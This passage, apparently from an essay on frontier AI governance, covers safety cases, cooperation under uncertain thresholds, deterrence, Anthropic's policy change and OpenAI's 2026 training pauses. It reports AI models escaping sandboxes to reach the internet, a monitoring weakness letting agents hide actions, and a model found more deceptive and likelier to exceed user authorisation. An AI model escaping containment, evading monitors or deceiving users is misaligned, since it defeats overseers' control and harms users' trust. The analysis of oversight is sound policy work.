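Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace safety cases to older safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea from deploying AI systems to developing them, which matters here because a model can try to escape before anyone releases it. Researchers at Anthropic would ideally like a safety case to conclude with a limit on the probability of catastrophe.

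Such limits take a lot of evidence. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one training run in 10,000 ends in an escape, a developer would need about 30,000 runs without one, since 0.9999^30,000 is about 0.05. The runs would also have to be independent and similar to the ones the developer planned next. Runs with a more capable model would differ from past ones, so most of the case for safety has to rest on reasoning about the safeguards rather than past runs.

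On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. (In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score.) Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star", and OpenAI admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

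The proposed case covers how the developer trains the model to behave, how it contains the model and how it monitors it. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure. Someone outside the team that wrote the case must write a dissent that looks for flaws in it, and the training team must reply. The head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist can each veto the run. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

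The automatic pause is probably the best part of the guidelines, because it doesn't require a busy person to decide to stop. The vetoes are weaker than they look, since all three people work for a company that wants the run to continue. The guidelines also have a significant gap. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that they cover only RL training, not the use of finished models inside and outside the company.

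thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes the guidelines but worries that they work by listing risks. Even if OpenAI followed all of them, he doesn't think they would add up to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. This is the problem of the missing column again. A case that answers every risk on its list shows that the system is safe only if the list is complete.

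OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release. OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, planned to put six people inside the company for four months to examine, among other things, whether training had rewarded models for subverting their developer.

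Outside assessors make the burden of proof more meaningful, because otherwise OpenAI decides whether its own argument is good enough. However, thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* points out that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

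### When the threshold belongs to everyone

A safety case governs one developer, but several developers may be approaching the same danger. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied a similar problem in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). In their experiment, groups of ten students could pay to avoid a catastrophe that would cost each student €15.

Each player had ten chips worth €0.10 and ten worth €1. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each of the ten players. The group avoided the catastrophe if its contributions reached a threshold. Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips, while for others it was equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200. Before contributing, the players could propose targets and make nonbinding pledges.

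With a known threshold, an equal share is 15 chips, which costs a player €6. If the others have contributed 135, she does better to contribute her share, because withholding it would save her €6 but lose her €15. With the unknown threshold, one more €1 chip reduces the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to her. Adding the €0.05 return, she gets back €0.20 for her euro, while the group as a whole gets back €2. Each player therefore does better by stopping, even though everyone would be better off if all kept contributing.

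The students behaved much as this arithmetic predicts. Groups that knew the threshold usually avoided the catastrophe, even when they didn't know exactly how much it would cost them. Cooperation collapsed in groups that didn't know where the threshold was.

By the same arithmetic, if the threshold lies in a range *w* chips wide, another €1 chip is worth giving up only when 15/*w* + 0.05 is at least 1, so *w* can be no more than about 16. In a 2014 follow-up, *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points*, Barrett and Dannenberg found that behaviour did differ markedly on either side of this limit.

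Unlike these students, the leading AI companies are few and deal with one another repeatedly, and one of them could cause a disaster alone, however careful the rest were. The experiments still give a reason to measure thresholds better, even when nobody can measure them exactly, because a narrower range might be enough to make restraint worthwhile for each company.

### Deterring a rival who crosses

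Governments might threaten rivals instead of trusting them. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that saw a rival making an aggressive bid for AI dominance would sabotage the project, for example with a cyberattack on its data centres. States would not make such a bid because they would expect the sabotage.

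Deterrence works only if restraint makes an attack less likely. Suppose a state would lose 100 if sabotaged and gain 30 by crossing the threshold. If rivals sabotage 80 per cent of projects that cross and 10 per cent of those that don't, crossing adds 70 to the state's expected loss, and it should hold back. If rivals can hardly tell the difference and sabotage 50 per cent of projects that cross and 40 per cent of the others, crossing adds only 10. The state should then cross, since it may well be attacked anyway.

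Even the better intelligence produces many mistakes when crossings are rare. If ten projects in a hundred cross the threshold, rivals sabotage eight of them and nine of the 90 that stay below it, so more than half of the attacks hit a state that did what its rivals wanted.

This is a serious problem for any trigger based on capability. In August 2026, OpenAI was unsure whether Astra had reached the Critical level, and a foreign intelligence agency would usually know less. States could use a trigger they can see, such as the size of a data centre, which would make the threat clearer. But developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same computers, so a fixed size limit would gradually stop matching the danger.

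### Why Anthropic dropped its pause pledge

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Competition can change which option in the loss table is best. Suppose a rival will build an equally dangerous model whatever the developer does, and the damage of 100 falls on everyone. The losses in the right-hand column become 100 for proceeding, 110 for the safeguards and 125 for holding. Proceeding now has the lowest loss in both columns, so it is the best choice under all three rules. A developer with a long lead, however, can use the time to reduce the danger before anyone else builds such a model.

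So the new policy makes sense if the assumption is right, but the assumption is extreme. Two dangerous models can do more damage than one, and each developer's weights are another target for thieves. If the developer's own model would add *d* to the damage, holding is better than proceeding whenever *p* × *d* is more than 25. A rival might also slow down if the developer holds.

Nobody can measure the lead well either. If two companies are about level and both follow this rule, neither will pause, even if both would prefer a joint pause. The original pledge was hard to keep, but a rival could at least rely on it.

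### The pauses of August and September 2026

Six months later, OpenAI did pause some of its training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the decision to the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra. The company stopped RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested smaller ones.

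OpenAI also required more evidence of good behaviour throughout training. For more capable models using tools, it introduced monitoring that examines their internal activity at every token and passes suspicious cases to more expensive AI investigators. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it monitored, which gives some idea of what the approach in the middle row of the table costs.

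The new controls didn't prevent another escape. In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused again. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. During the pause, teams of AI agents tried to break out of the research systems and found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their sandboxes and reach the internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws.

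This is a good argument for short pauses. Holding a model for months might count as a loss of 25 in the table, but holding it for eleven days is a much smaller loss. The developer also learns how well its safeguards work, which was the most uncertain number in the table. A pause in which nobody looked for flaws would have delayed the danger by eleven days and achieved little else.

The pauses also show the limits of a company's self-imposed restraint. An incident triggered the September pause, and OpenAI itself decided when to end it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed the weaknesses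 affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI before he resigned, thinks the company guarantees failures by waiting for problems and then fixing them. In an essay summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he argues for learning instead from nuclear engineering and aviation, which build in enough redundancy that one mistake doesn't cause a disaster. He is right that learning from incidents works only while the incidents are survivable. OpenAI's safety cases partly address his criticism, though they appeared only after two escapes.

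OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra for a different reason. The company said tests showed the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and more likely to go beyond what users had authorised. It could decide this without locating any capability threshold, because it only had to compare the new model with the old one.

OpenAI doesn't want to depend on voluntary restraint either. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, asks Congress for mandatory national safety rules based on capability. Rules that bound every American developer would weaken the argument that a rival will proceed anyway, although they would not bind foreign developers. But a regulator would have as much trouble locating a capability threshold as everyone else. It could more easily check whether a training run is connected to the internet, whether an unanswered alert stops the run, and whether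 someone outside the company has read the safety case.
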